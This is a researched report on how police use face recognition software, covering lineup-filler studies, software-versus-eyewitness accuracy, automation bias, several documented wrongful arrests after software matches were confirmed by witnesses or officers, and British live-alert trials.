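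The procedure resembles sending a witness a single photo and mentioning that an expert has already confirmed it. In a photo array, the witness would not know which face the expert meant. The participants also answered seconds after the video, while a real witness may answer days or months later, with a weaker memory. It is unknown whether "the software found him" would have more influence than "a super-recogniser recognised him", although people who compared photographs in Maryland followed a computer's answers and a human's about equally.

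### Fillers that protect the innocent and the guilty

Good fillers protect an innocent suspect by drawing some of the mistaken picks away from him, which *Measuring lineup fairness from eyewitness identification data using a multinomial processing tree* calls siphoning. Fillers who resemble the suspect more closely should draw more of these picks. But they also make the culprit harder to find when he is in the lineup. Carlson, Jones and colleagues (2019) point out in *Lineup fairness* that even a witness with a good memory may fail if the faces are too similar.

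Face recognition software can also choose fillers, the people in a lineup who are not suspects. Bergold and Heaton (2018), in *Does filler database size influence identification accuracy?*, used it to select fillers from databases of 5,000, 25,000 and 125,000 photos. Larger databases supplied fillers who looked more like the suspect. Witnesses were then less likely to identify the culprit when present, and less likely to say the culprit was absent when that was true. They picked more fillers in both cases. Such picks seldom lead to an arrest, but they leave the police without a useful witness.

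A master's thesis from the University of Bristol, *Is eyewitness memory better when a Face Recognition System selects the lineup* (2025), compared lineup fillers chosen with the help of software to those chosen by people. Each of the 3,000 participants watched a mock crime and then saw one of the lineups. Those who saw the lineups chosen with software made more false identifications and were worse at telling guilty suspects from innocent ones, however similar the fillers were to the suspect. One possible reason is that a filler the software scores as similar to the suspect may not look similar to a witness.

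Much of the disagreement over fillers arises because researchers and police choose them differently. Researchers know what the culprit looks like and have often chosen fillers who resemble him, even for lineups with an innocent suspect. The police usually choose fillers who resemble the suspect. In *The single lineup paradigm*, Oriet and Fitzgerald (2017) showed that this choice changes the result. In their first experiment, 390 people watched a three-second video of one of two men, then all saw a lineup with the same suspect, who was guilty only for those who had watched his video.

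In three experiments of this kind, fillers who looked more like the suspect led witnesses to miss more culprits but did little to protect an innocent suspect. When Oriet and Fitzgerald instead matched the fillers to the culprit, witnesses picked both guilty and innocent suspects less often if the fillers looked more like the culprit. The innocent suspect in the first experiment was a moderate lookalike of the culprit. Judges in a pilot study had rated the two men as more alike than about 95 percent of the pairs they compared. A search of millions of faces would find a much closer lookalike.

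In *Optimizing the selection of fillers in police lineups*, Colloff, Wilson and colleagues (2021) found that the best fillers matched the witness's description but otherwise looked unlike the suspect. Compared with fillers who looked more like the suspect, they raised identifications of the culprit by about 10 percent and left mistaken identifications largely unchanged. In a second experiment, the researchers chose fillers by their resemblance to the culprit, which is normally possible only in a laboratory. When the fillers looked unlike the culprit, witnesses picked both guilty and innocent suspects more often and were worse at telling them apart.

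Their explanation uses a simplified face with 20 features, each of which has five possible forms. The witness's description covers five features, and everybody in the lineup shares those with the culprit. An innocent person has a one in five chance of matching the culprit on each of the other 15, which adds three matches on average, for a total of eight. The culprit's own photo matches on all 20. The more features a photo shares with the culprit, the more familiar it looks to the witness.

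The model also applies to a lookalike found by software. Among a million men who fit the description, about one should match the culprit on at least 12 of the other 15 features, or 17 in all. This assumes that the software and the witness use the same features, so it exaggerates how familiar the lookalike would seem to the witness. The table shows what happens if the police choose fillers who share another five features with the suspect.

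| Suspect | Features he shares with the culprit | Features a filler shares with the culprit, if matched only to the description | Features a filler shares with the culprit, if also matched to the suspect on five more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guilty | 20 | 8 | 12 |
| Ordinary innocent man | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Innocent lookalike | 17 | 8 | 11 |

The closer fillers do not change the risk to an ordinary innocent suspect, because resembling him does not make them resemble the culprit. In that case, their only effect is to help a guilty suspect escape notice. But they give a lookalike some protection by reducing his lead over the fillers from nine features to six. Colloff and colleagues' simulations likewise predict that fillers who look unlike the suspect should increase mistaken identifications when he is an innocent lookalike. They did not test this, because their innocent suspect was of only average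 similarity.

The advice that works best for suspects in general may therefore be wrong for suspects found by a face search. But fillers who look more like the suspect would also make witnesses miss more culprits whom the software had found correctly. How much that matters depends on how often the search is right, which the police usually don't know.

In a face search, the police have a picture of the culprit, which they normally lack. They could choose fillers who resemble this probe image, much as Argueta and colleagues chose theirs using a photo of the culprit. In that experiment, witnesses still picked the lookalike from the largest gallery more than twice as often as the average filler. Choosing fillers from nearer the top of the candidate list might narrow this gap further, but one of them could be the culprit. If a witness then picked him, the police would record it as a mistake.

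Letting the suspect stand out is not a solution either. In *Unfair Lineups Don't Just Make Witnesses Choose More Often*, Colloff, Wade and Strange showed 8,925 people lineups with a suspect who had a distinctive feature. In some lineups, they used one of three police techniques to stop the feature from giving him away. In the others, the unfair lineups, they left it as it was. According to the Association for Psychological Science, the unfair lineups also made it harder for people to distinguish guilty from innocent suspects and to judge whether their own answer was right. The comparison with a face search is imperfect, because anybody can see a distinctive feature, while a lookalike stands out only to someone who remembers the culprit, so an officer checking the array for fairness would have more difficulty noticing that the lookalike stands out.

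### Software compared with eyewitnesses

The strongest evidence in favour of the software comes from a 2024 study by Kleider-Offutt, a psychologist at Georgia State University, and colleagues. They showed 237 people six videos of real robberies, break-ins and purse snatchings, in which the culprit's face was visible for an average of 8.5 seconds. After each video and a short unrelated task, the participants tried to pick the culprit from a lineup of six. The researchers then had FaceNet, a freely available face recognition program, compare frames from the same videos with the same lineup photos.

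| | Clear videos: culprit picked | Clear videos: innocent suspect picked | Unclear videos: culprit picked | Unclear videos: innocent suspect picked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 43% | 11% | 39% | 15% |
| People | 34% | 15% | 24% | 28% |

The software was significantly better than people at telling guilty suspects from innocent ones, with both clear and unclear videos. With the unclear videos, people picked the innocent suspect slightly more often than the culprit, so a pick was no evidence of guilt. This exact result may not hold elsewhere, because there were only three unclear videos and the researchers had chosen the faces most like the culprits as innocent suspects. The software also had an advantage because it could compare the images directly, while people had to remember the face.

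These results are a good reason to use software to find suspects. If a shop has a recording of a thief, a search may produce a better lead than an employee's memory of the same recording. Kleider-Offutt and colleagues found that matches with the very highest similarity scores were always correct, and they suggest that police could prioritize such matches if further studies confirm this.

But the program chose among only six faces. In a gallery of millions, the best lookalike may often reach a score that no innocent person reached in a lineup of six. The innocent suspects in the study also resembled the culprit only modestly. The lineup faces' average ratings for similarity to the culprit ranged from about 17 to 35 on a scale from 0 to 100.

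The same results are a poor reason to let a witness check the software. A witness's check is useful only if the witness is often right when the software is wrong, and the overall scores do not measure how often this happened. The participants had also seen only the video that the software used, so a victim who saw the robber up close might do better.

The software's higher average accuracy doesn't help an innocent man once a search has returned his photo. The witness then has to reject one of the faces that the software rated most similar to the culprit's.

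## Arrests in which a witness or store employee picked the software's candidate

Police in the United States have arrested several innocent people after a witness or store employee picked the face recognition software's candidate from a photo array. Court documents detail two of these arrests, those of Robert Williams in Detroit and Robert Dillon in Florida. Both men became suspects only because of a face search, and prosecutors dropped the charges against them.

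Most of the details come from the plaintiffs' complaints, which give one side's account. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a campaigning group that opposes police use of face recognition, represents both men. The Williams account is better supported because Kovera also drew on the detectives' sworn testimony. The claims about how police treated Dillon are still allegations.

### Robert Williams

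On 2 October 2018, a man stole watches worth about $3,800 from a Shinola store in Detroit. According to the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2023), he spent two minutes in the store, mostly with his back to the cameras, which filmed him from above and from a distance. His baseball cap hid part of his face. A salesperson spoke to him face to face for about 25 seconds in good light.

The Detroit police did nothing with the case for five months. In March 2019 a detective submitted a still from the video for a face search, and the Michigan State Police sent back a report naming Williams. The report carried a warning in capital letters that the result was only a lead and did not justify an arrest. It did not include a similarity score or the other candidates, and the Detroit police did not ask for either.

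Donald Bussa, the detective who took over the case in May, tried to show photos to people who had been in the store. A Shinola representative told him that the company did not want to force its employees to appear in court, and the one employee he approached never took part. He then turned to Katherine Johnston, a contractor who worked on theft prevention for Shinola. She had not been in the store during the theft and had only watched the same video as Bussa.

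Detective Steve Posey showed Johnston the six-photo array on 30 July 2019 and warned her that the thief might not be in it. She already knew that face recognition had produced a suspect, though accounts differ on which detective told her. Bussa, who knew which photo was of Williams, stayed in the room. Johnston compared the photos with a still she had brought from the video and picked Williams after seven minutes. Neither detective recorded how confident she was.

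Kovera considers the seven minutes a sign of error, because accurate witnesses usually decide within seconds. In the studies she cites, the cut-off that best separated fast, mostly correct identifications from slow, mostly wrong ones was at most 36 seconds. But those witnesses were working from memory, while Johnston was comparing pictures, which may take longer even when the answer is right. The delay still suggests the likeness was not obvious to her.

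A cap and a difference in race also made Johnston's task harder. In one experiment that Kovera describes, 45 percent of participants judged a lineup correctly after watching a bareheaded robber, but only 27 percent did so when he wore a cap that covered his hair. Johnston is white and Williams is Black, and a review of 39 articles found that the ratio of correct to incorrect identifications was more than twice as high for faces of the witness's own race. These are memory studies too, so they indicate only roughly how much either one would affect someone looking at a still.

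The evidence supports both routes to error, as Kovera argues, but one detail weakens the case for the second. The software had matched the thief with an expired licence photo of Williams. His newer licence photo was also on file, but the search had not returned it as a likely match, and Bussa put that newer photo in the array. Johnston may therefore have seen a picture that looked less like the thief than the one the software had found, which makes it more plausible that hearing about the match influenced her choice.

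Bussa requested an arrest warrant the same day, citing a face recognition "hit" and Johnston's pick. According to the complaint, he did not mention that she had not seen the theft, that she knew about the match or that she had used a still from the video. He also left out evidence that pointed to somebody else. Bussa believed the thief had probably stolen from other shops too, and the police had a licence plate number from those thefts that had no connection to Williams. Neither the prosecutors nor the magistrate received the video.

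In January 2020 police arrested Williams outside his home in front of his wife and two young daughters, and he spent about 30 hours in jail. His lawyers say he was driving home from work outside Detroit at the time of the theft, and Bussa had never tried to check where he was. When officers showed Williams the still, he held it next to his face, and they realised he was not the man in the picture. Prosecutors dropped the charges two weeks after the arrest, and Detroit later settled his lawsuit.

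### Robert Dillon

Shortly before midnight on 2 November 2023, police in Jacksonville Beach responded to a report that a man in a McDonald's had repeatedly asked a girl under twelve to leave with him. An officer watched the security footage the next morning. According to the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026), he photographed the screen with his phone, and the police later ran the face search on these photos instead of stills from the video file. The man's face was partly in shadow and turned away from the camera.

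Brenda Wilson, the restaurant's manager, had been working that night. She told the investigating officer, Scott O'Connell, that she had been busy and had not seen or heard everything the man said to the girl. But she had seen him in the restaurant several times before and called him a "regular customer".

O'Connell sent the photos to other police agencies. In December, James Walters, a sergeant at the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office, replied that a face recognition program had found a "93% match on facial features" to Robert Dillon. Dillon, a crab fisherman, lived in Fort Myers, more than 300 miles away. His lawyers believe Walters did not explain the limits of the result or say how many other candidates the search had returned.

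It is unclear which program Walters used. The ACLU's original complaint from June, *Dillon v City of Jacksonville Beach Complaint* (2026), identifies the program as FACES, a system that the Pinellas County sheriff runs for police across Florida. The FACES database held more than 38.5 million images in 2022. The amended complaint from July no longer says the match came from FACES and drops the Pinellas sheriff as a defendant.

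O'Connell phoned Dillon on the day he received the match. Dillon recalls O'Connell saying he was looking at Dillon's mugshot and the surveillance video and was "convinced it was you". Dillon said he had never been to Jacksonville Beach and had only passed its exit on the highway. He also said he had a scar from his hairline to his nose.

On 10 January 2024 another officer showed Wilson six photos, first one at a time and then together. Wilson picked Dillon and wrote that she was 100 percent sure. Nobody showed any photos to the girl.

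O'Connell applied for an arrest warrant more than six months later. Dillon's lawyers allege that he left out Wilson's description of the man as a regular customer and the fact that Dillon lived 300 miles away. The alleged omission was especially serious because Wilson had picked Dillon as the regular customer she remembered. If she was right, Dillon, who normally spent six days a week catching crabs off Florida's west coast, was also regularly travelling to the McDonald's on the other side of the state.

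O'Connell also allegedly left out the results of a search of the county's licence plate readers, which had not recorded either of Dillon's two vehicles on the day of the incident, the day before or the day after. This evidence is weaker because he could have come in another car or taken a road without a reader. If the readers record half of all visiting cars, for example, finding no record halves the odds that he was there.

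O'Connell had requested the plate search the day before Wilson saw the array, but the result came two days after her pick. A detective who already has an identification may be tempted to explain away such a result. Dillon's lawyers say that O'Connell never followed up on the result.

They list further omissions:

- Dillon's denial and his description of the scar
- the poor quality of the searched image
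- the limits of face recognition, which the department's own policy treats as only a source of leads
- the fact that Wilson had seen all six photos together, although the application described the array as sequential
- the fact that she had not witnessed the man's approach to the girl

The man did not order at the counter, so the lawyers think he used the restaurant's app or website, which would have left a phone number, an email address or payment details. They say the police never asked for these records. O'Connell also apparently did not look for footage of the man's earlier visits, which might have shown him more clearly. Either the records or the footage could have helped to clear Dillon and find the right man.

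According to the warrant application, Wilson had picked "the same subject identified by Sergeant Walters using facial recognition technology". The application thus presented the match and the pick as two separate pieces of evidence. The judge signed the warrant the next day. A sheriff's deputy arrested Dillon in August 2024, and Dillon spent a night in jail. Prosecutors dropped the charges in October, after his lawyer provided evidence that he had been at work on the day in question, according to Reason's *ACLU Sues After Facial Recognition Falsely Identifies Florida Man*.

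In their account of the array, Dillon's lawyers do not allege that anybody told Wilson about the face search. They argue that Dillon, as the software's choice, was almost certain to be the closest match in the array, and that Wilson's pick "merely repeated" the software's error. The evidence therefore suggests that Wilson picked Dillon because of a resemblance to the suspect, rather than because she knew about the software's match. O'Connell did know about the 93 percent score and, if Dillon remembers the call correctly, had made up his mind before Wilson saw any photos.

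The lawyers' argument is plausible but too strong. Only about a fifth of the students in Argueta and colleagues' experiment picked the lookalike from the largest gallery, so a witness can often reject the software's wrong candidate. A search with a poor image may also return someone who resembles the image more than the man, but Wilson had seen the man several times, which should have helped her. She may have known him less well than "regular" suggests, or chosen the closest likeness once she could compare all six photos.

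### Four more arrests

Public accounts of four other cases are shorter but include a witness who picked the wrong person. In July 2019, six months before the Williams arrest, Detroit police arrested Michael Oliver. News reports said a man had grabbed a teacher's phone and the teacher picked Oliver from a photo array. Oliver had tattoos on his arms, but the man in the teacher's video did not. The ACLU says Oliver spent three days in custody and faced charges for weeks.

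Porcha Woodruff's case also comes from Detroit. According to a statement from the prosecutor's office reported by Fortune (2023), face recognition identified her as a suspect in a robbery and carjacking, and detectives then showed the victim a photo lineup. He picked Woodruff, who was pregnant, though he had not described a pregnant woman.

Harvey Murphy sued two retail companies in 2024 after Houston police arrested him over the robbery of a sunglasses shop. According to news reports on his lawsuit, the companies had used face recognition to identify him, and a shop employee who was present during the robbery picked him from a photo array. Murphy said he had been in California at the time. It is possible that the employee had heard about the search at work, since the retailers ran it rather than the police.

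New York police arrested Trevis Williams in April 2025 after a woman picked him from a photo array as the man who had exposed himself to her. According to news reports, she had described a man who was about eight inches shorter than Williams and weighed much less, and phone location data placed Williams miles away at the time.

The table compares the six cases. The last column gives the route to error that the available evidence best supports.

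| Person arrested | Who made the pick | Had they seen the event? | What they knew of the search | What should have excluded the suspect | Route to error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robert Williams, 2020 | Theft-prevention contractor | No, only the video | A detective told her of the match | He was reportedly driving home from work | Both |
| Robert Dillon, 2024 | Restaurant manager | Partly: she saw the man that night | No allegation that she knew | The culprit was a regular; Dillon lived 300 miles away | Lookalike |
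| Michael Oliver, 2019 | Teacher whose phone the man took | Yes | No evidence that he knew | Tattoos on his arms | Lookalike |
| Porcha Woodruff, 2023 | Carjacking victim | Yes | No evidence that he knew | Late pregnancy | Lookalike |
| Harvey Murphy, 2023 | Shop employee | Yes | Unclear; retailers ran the search | He said he was in California | Lookalike, possibly both |
| Trevis Williams, 2025 | Victim | Yes | No evidence that she knew | Height, weight and phone location | Lookalike |

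Only the Robert Williams case has direct evidence that the person who picked the software's candidate knew about the face recognition search. Other witnesses may have known, since a detective can mention a match on the phone without writing it down. The NACDL, an American association of defence lawyers, warns that witnesses sometimes know about the search and that this can influence them. But many witnesses may never have heard of the software.

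A single case also cannot prove that resemblance caused the mistake, because a witness who guesses will sometimes pick the suspect even if he looks nothing like the culprit. To show that a face search increases the risk, researchers have to compare many arrays, as Argueta and colleagues did.

In three of the six cases, the evidence against the match was a physical feature that a portrait does not show: tattoos, a pregnancy, or height and weight. The police could have compared each suspect's body with the witness's description or the video before making an arrest. In the other three cases, the suspect was reportedly somewhere else at the time of the crime. Checking either kind of evidence did not require skill at comparing faces.

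### How many cases are known

An article by Wessler, a lawyer at the ACLU, counted at least seven known wrongful arrests. The ACLU later put the number at 15 in June 2026, in *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026). In September 2026, Attack of the Fanboy's *How did an AI facial recognition match land a Tennessee grandmother in jail for months?* gave the latest figure, at least 16, from Clare Garvie, who now works at the Policing Project. The number rose partly because of new arrests and partly because older ones became public later.

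According to both Dillon complaints, a witness picked the software's candidate from a photo array in more than half of the 15 cases (at least eight). The complaints specify an array or lineup in five cases: those of Oliver, Robert Williams, Woodruff, Dillon and Jalil Richardson, a North Carolina man whom the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office wrongly arrested. The cases of Trevis Williams and Christopher Gatlin, whose St. Louis array appears in an earlier section, bring the number to seven. In several of the remaining cases, a police officer confirmed the match.

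The number of wrongful arrests depends on which cases the ACLU includes. The amended complaint lists 14 people who were clearly wrongfully arrested. Another ACLU list adds Jason Killinger, whom police arrested in Reno after a casino's system matched him with a banned customer. Murphy does not appear to be among the 15, since Texas is not on the ACLU's list of states involved. His case may be missing because the retailers, not the police, ran the search.

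The complaint also describes Willie Allen Lynch, whom Jacksonville police arrested in 2015 after a search with a poor photograph. He maintained that the match was false but could not get enough information about the system to challenge it. The ACLU's list of wrongful arrests omits his case because whether he was the right man is still disputed, and such a list can include only errors that someone has exposed.

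These arrests often become public only months or years later. The amended complaint gives the dates of both the arrest and the first public report for 12 people, and the median gap is about ten months. The gap was almost three and a half years for Gatlin and nearly five for Kimberlee Williams, whom police arrested in Oklahoma at the request of police in Maryland. Some arrests from 2025 and 2026 are therefore probably not public yet.

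Nearly all of the people in Wessler's earlier count were Black. Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man* reports that Dillon is white but that most of those wrongly arrested have been Black. This pattern could come from higher false match rates for Black faces, a mugshot gallery with many Black people in it, or police using searches more often against Black suspects, and the arrests alone are not enough to tell these causes apart.

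### What a list of wrongful arrests leaves out

A list of wrongful arrests shows that a face search and a photo array can both fail in the same case. It cannot show how often this happens, because nobody has published how many searches led to an array, how many suspects in those arrays were guilty, or how many innocent candidates witnesses rejected.

According to the original Dillon complaint, FACES alone handles more than 8,000 searches a month, or about 96,000 a year. Florida has only three of the known wrongful arrests, but this does not show that errors are extremely rare, because most searches presumably do not lead to an arrest and one investigation may involve several searches. Dillon's lawyers also believe that the agency running the system does not audit it for accuracy. If so, even its operators would not know how many results were wrong.

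The list also leaves out every case in which a human check worked. In 2025 a search wrongly matched Angela Lipps, a Tennessee woman, with a suspect in bank thefts in Fargo and neighbouring West Fargo, North Dakota. According to her lawsuit, as summarised by Attack of the Fanboy, West Fargo police saw the match and declined to seek charges because nothing corroborated it. Fargo police obtained a warrant, and she spent more than five months in custody. If the West Fargo police alone had seen the match, nobody would have counted it as an error.

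Witnesses who reject an innocent candidate are also missing from the record. Eight wrongful arrests would result from about 40 arrays with innocent candidates if witnesses pick the innocent candidate 20 percent of the time, or from about 800 if they do so 1 percent of the time, and the arrests would look the same either way. For the same reason, although more than half of the known cases involved an array, this does not mean that arrays make wrongful arrests more likely, since detectives may simply use them often.

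Undiscovered errors would make the true number higher. An innocent person may plead guilty to a minor charge or never learn that the police ran a face search. According to Attack of the Fanboy, Wessler said that police sometimes deliberately avoid making notes about their use of AI. Even where someone tracks errors, estimates can differ widely. Biometric Update's *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training* reports that the Reno casino's security director testified that about 10 percent of the system's alerts were false, while a former security officer put the figure closer to 50 percent.

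The known cases may also be unusual, because someone with a clear alibi, a visible pregnancy or a good lawyer has a better chance of proving a mistake. The evidence against the match may therefore be stronger in these cases than in a typical false match, where the innocent suspect lives nearby, has no alibi and is about the right height.

### Responses from police and suppliers

Police leaders have mostly blamed individual investigators. James Craig, then Detroit's police chief, said Bussa had done "clearly sloppy, sloppy investigative work". He also estimated that the technology would misidentify people 96 percent of the time if the police used it alone.

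Craig did not present this as a measurement, but it would imply that the software's candidate had only a 4 percent chance of being guilty before a witness saw the array. At the rates in the earlier worked example, a witness's pick would raise that chance to 29 percent for an ordinary suspect and to between 6 and 7 percent for a lookalike. By the chief's estimate, even a pick by a real eyewitness from a proper array would have been weak grounds for arresting the candidate.

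Jacksonville Beach police said only that they submit all warrant requests to the State Attorney's Office, which decides whether to proceed. After Dillon sued, the city said it does not comment on pending litigation, according to News From The States. Jacksonville's sheriff, T.K. Waters, whose office ran the search, said he would probably kick out an officer who came to him with a face recognition hit as probable cause. The Pinellas sheriff's office said results are "never 'matches'" and that it was wrong to arrest someone solely because the software had returned their photo.

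These statements omit Wilson's pick. When O'Connell and Bussa asked for warrants, each had the software's result and a person who had chosen the suspect from six photos, so a rule that forbids arrests based only on a match would not have stopped either of them. Jacksonville Beach's policy already required officers to make their own "identity determination" and not rely solely on the software. Dillon's lawyers argue that an officer could reasonably think a photo array satisfied that requirement.

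Suppliers, including Clearview AI, whose software produced the match in the Lipps case, likewise describe their products as a source of leads. DataWorks, which supplied software to both the Detroit police and the Michigan State Police, warned Detroit when bidding for its contract that some images might be "unsearchable" unless someone corrected the angle and lighting. Biometric Update, which covers the industry, blames police bias and bad procedure for the wrongful arrests. It also disputes the ACLU's claim that different algorithms can give very different measures of similarity, saying this is true only of relatively inaccurate algorithms.

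The suppliers' argument has merit, because in all six cases the police had or could have obtained information that contradicted the match. But better software would not solve the problem illustrated by the Dillon case, because a search without a threshold still returns lookalikes when the culprit is not in the gallery.

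## How police officers and shop staff have confirmed matches themselves

In several American cases, a police officer or another official confirmed the software's match. In shops, the person confirming it is usually an employee who has just received an alert. Unlike many of the witnesses in the previous section, these people normally know that software produced the match.

### Nijeer Parks

In 2019 a shoplifting suspect at a hotel in Woodbridge, New Jersey, gave police a fake Tennessee driving licence, then drove off, almost hitting an officer. According to CNN (2021), two eyewitnesses said the photo on the licence matched the man they had seen. The police had the photo run through a face recognition search, which returned a picture of Nijeer Parks.

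An officer who had seen the suspect before he fled looked at the face recognition result, which pointed to a man named Parks, and said he thought it matched his memory (Wessler, 2024, *Police Say a Simple Warning Will Prevent Face Recognition Wrongful Arrests*). Parks later sued. The *Amicus Curiae Brief of the American Civil Liberties Union* (Wessler, Reisman and colleagues, 2024), written in his support, argues that the police declared him their suspect just thirty minutes after receiving the lead, without taking one reliable step to confirm it.

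The similarity score was 594 out of 1,000, which a witness in the lawsuit called "not a very high number". The warrant applications instead described a "high profile comparison", a term the ACLU's lawyers think the officers made up. The police side also told the court that the software gives the probability that a match is correct, but similarity scores do not give that probability.

The officer was an eyewitness, so his agreement was stronger evidence than that of a colleague who had only compared photographs. But he was judging a single photo, without fillers, that a search had selected because it resembled what appeared to be the suspect's portrait. Both the resemblance and his knowledge of the search could have misled him. In the experiment by Curley and colleagues, the closest to this situation, an expert's false "match" made people only slightly more likely to accept the wrong man.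 That suggests the resemblance may have misled the officer more, though an officer chasing a suspect has more at stake than a volunteer.

The police had better evidence that didn't depend on the suspect's face. Reisman, a lawyer who co-wrote the brief, lists a Dunkin' Donuts receipt in the suspect's abandoned rental car, fingerprints on a glass door, a water bottle with his DNA and a sneaker he lost while running. Parks spent ten days in jail and faced prosecution for nearly ten months.

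### Alonzo Sawyer

In March 2022 a man punched a bus driver near Baltimore and stole her phone. An analyst ran a still from the security footage through face recognition software, which returned Alonzo Sawyer as a match. According to 2023 reports in *Wired* and *The New Yorker*, Sawyer's former parole officer then identified him as the man in the footage. Police arrested Sawyer, who spent nine days in jail. His wife pointed out that he was taller and much older than the attacker and had a gap between his teeth.

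The parole officer had met Sawyer only twice. People recognise familiar faces much better than unfamiliar ones, but they become good at recognising a face by seeing it many times, with different expressions and in different light, and two meetings provide little of that. The attacker also wore a baseball cap and a face mask, which left little of his face to recognise.

The way police ask the question can also affect the answer. If they name a suspect when they show the picture, the parole officer only has to decide whether it could be him, and with half the face covered it could be many people. The parole officer might not have thought of Sawyer if they had asked an open question.

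His answer probably carried extra weight because he seemed to know Sawyer. An identification by someone who has worked with a suspect every week for years can be strong evidence, even when a face search first identified the suspect. A detective can find out how well a witness knows the suspect by asking how often and how recently they have met.

### Angela Lipps

In April and May 2025 a woman used stolen identities and fake identity documents to take money from banks around Fargo, North Dakota. Fargo's police had no face recognition software. Police in neighbouring West Fargo searched the photo on one of the fake documents with Clearview AI, and the software returned a social media photo of Angela Lipps, who lived about 1,200 miles away in Tennessee.

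A Fargo detective then compared the bank's surveillance footage with Lipps's driving licence and social media photos. According to Tom's Hardware's *Tennessee grandmother wrongly jailed for six months*, he concluded from her facial features, body type and hair that she was the thief.

The software had never compared Lipps with the woman in the footage. Dave Zibolski, then Fargo's police chief, admitted in March 2026 that his detectives had "assumed wrongly" that West Fargo had searched the surveillance photos as well, according to MPR News' *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest* (2026). He also pointed out that the person using a fake document may not be the person pictured on it. If Zibolski is right, the detective thought he was confirming a comparison the software had already made, but he was the first to make it. Someone who believes software has already made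 the comparison could easily look less carefully.

It is unclear whether the software made a mistake. The fraudster could have copied a photo of Lipps from the internet, in which case the match was correct but did not show who had used the document. If the photo showed somebody else, the match was false.

Lipps sued the city and the detective, Lucas Heck, for $10 million in September 2026. She alleges that Heck knew that she lived in Tennessee and that she did not match the woman on the video, and that he did not disclose that the match came from the fake document, according to Carmenaty (2026) in *Tennessee woman sues Fargo, detective over wrongful arrest tied to facial recognition*. The two women's faces, builds and tattoos allegedly differed, among other things, according to Gulf News' *Woman jailed for nearly 6 months after facial-recognition lead seeks $10 million*. Her lawyers, quoted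 in Biometric Update's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*, also say that no witness from the banks had identified her.

West Fargo's police had the same lead but did not seek charges, and told MPR News that they lacked the evidence to do so. According to the lawsuit, their rules allow only specially trained officers to use the software and forbid arrests based on a match alone. The rules may explain why they decided differently, but West Fargo's police also knew which picture they had searched.

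Before he admitted the errors, Zibolski defended the arrest by saying that a prosecutor and a judge had reviewed the case and found probable cause. *Woman files $10 million lawsuit against City of Fargo and Police detective* (Coen, 2026) quotes him as calling this "the criminal justice system at work". But the prosecutor and the judge could hardly have caught the error if the detective's account left out which picture the software had searched.

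US marshals arrested Lipps on 14 July 2025. She was in custody for about five months and ten days, which many reports round up to six months. Court records cited by Gulf News indicate that part of her time in a Tennessee jail was also for unrelated probation violations. The police say they first learned on 5 December that she was in custody. But Kramer, in *Attorney discusses potential lawsuit after Tennessee grandmother jailed by facial recognition error*, describes an email showing that six Fargo detectives received notice in July that she had been arrested.

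Her lawyer eventually cleared her with bank records, which the police could have asked for before the arrest. The records showed her buying cigarettes and depositing Social Security cheques in Tennessee at the time of the thefts. Prosecutors dropped the charges just before Christmas.

Biometric Update's *Police deny legal wrongdoing in arrest prompted by false facial recognition match* reports that the city and Heck answered the lawsuit in November 2026 and denied breaking the law. They deny that Heck presented Lipps as positively identified or failed to investigate further, and say investigators used face recognition alongside other methods. They also claim immunity and argue that any fault lies with Lipps or with parties the city does not control. But they concede that the department had no written policy on face recognition and gave no training of its own.

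Electric 94.9's *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident's $10 million suit* (2026) reports that the city wants the judge to dismiss the case with prejudice, which would prevent Lipps from bringing the same claims again. The city's answer is more combative than the police were in March. At that time, Zibolski attributed "steps that we overlooked" to a possible lack of knowledge rather than malice, according to KFGO's *Fargo Police Chief Dave Zibolski gives update on Angela Lipps investigation* (2026).

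By then, Zibolski had sent the surveillance photos to the state's own face recognition service, nearly a year after the thefts. His detectives had thought this search was already done, and it brought other people to their attention, according to KVRR's *Fargo Police admit errors in Angela Lipps investigation, implement new AI policy*. Under the department's new policy, *Facial Recognition Technology Use* (2026), officers must submit every available picture of a suspect and may not use other police departments' systems. The policy also lists automation bias among the subjects officers should learn about.

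### Untrained searchers and missing evidence

Three cases are too few to show whether the officials involved were unusually careless. Two wider US reviews suggest that poor checks were common, though neither measured how often checks failed.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in September 2023 on seven law enforcement agencies, including the FBI and the Secret Service. All seven at first let staff use commercial or non-profit face recognition services without requiring training, and staff ran about 60,000 searches under those conditions. By April 2023, only two of the agencies required training. The FBI recommended a course, but only 10 of the 196 people with access to one service had completed it.

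The GAO counted searches and training records, not wrong matches, so its figures do not show how many errors the untrained staff accepted. Training might not have helped much, depending on what it covered. Despite years of experience, the Australian passport staff in White and colleagues' experiment did no better than students. A short course could still teach an investigator that a similarity score is not a probability, or that a search can return a list that does not include the person sought.

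In January 2025, *The Washington Post* reported on records from 23 police departments that had documented their use of face recognition in detail. Fifteen of the departments, in 12 states, had arrested people identified by the software without any independent evidence linking them to the crime. Police described one uncorroborated result as a "100% match" in a report.

The newspaper also counted at least eight wrongful arrests. According to Tom's Hardware's summary, investigators in each case had skipped basic steps, such as checking an alibi or comparing physical descriptions. The 15 departments are not a fair sample of American police, since many others keep poor records or refuse to release them. A person arrested without corroboration may also be the right person.

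In some cases it is hard to tell whether anyone checked the match. Wessler describes an Indiana warrant based only on a detective's statement that he had watched the footage and used Clearview AI "to positively identify the female suspect". The detective may have compared the faces carefully or copied the name from the screen. In Louisiana, police obtained a warrant for Randal Quran Reid based solely on an incorrect Clearview result, although their agency had signed a contract that required further research. Reid, who lived in Georgia and had never been to Louisiana, spent nearly a week in jail.

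These records show that officers treated matches as identifications, but not why. Automation bias is one explanation. Workload is another, since a detective with many open cases might also treat an anonymous tip as an identification. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers would need to compare how the same department handled leads from software and leads of similar quality from people.

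### Live alerts on British streets

British police also use live face recognition, in which cameras scan people as they walk past and compare their faces with a watchlist of wanted people. When a similarity score exceeds the threshold, officers receive an alert with the two images. They have to decide quickly whether to stop the person, who may be about to disappear into a crowd.

Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray of the University of Essex watched officers decide whether to confirm matches at six of the face recognition trials that London's Metropolitan Police held between 2016 and 2019. Their independent report covers 42 alerts.

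| What happened | Number of alerts |
|---|---|
| Officers judged the match not credible | 16 |
| Officers decided to stop the person but lost them in the crowd | 4 |
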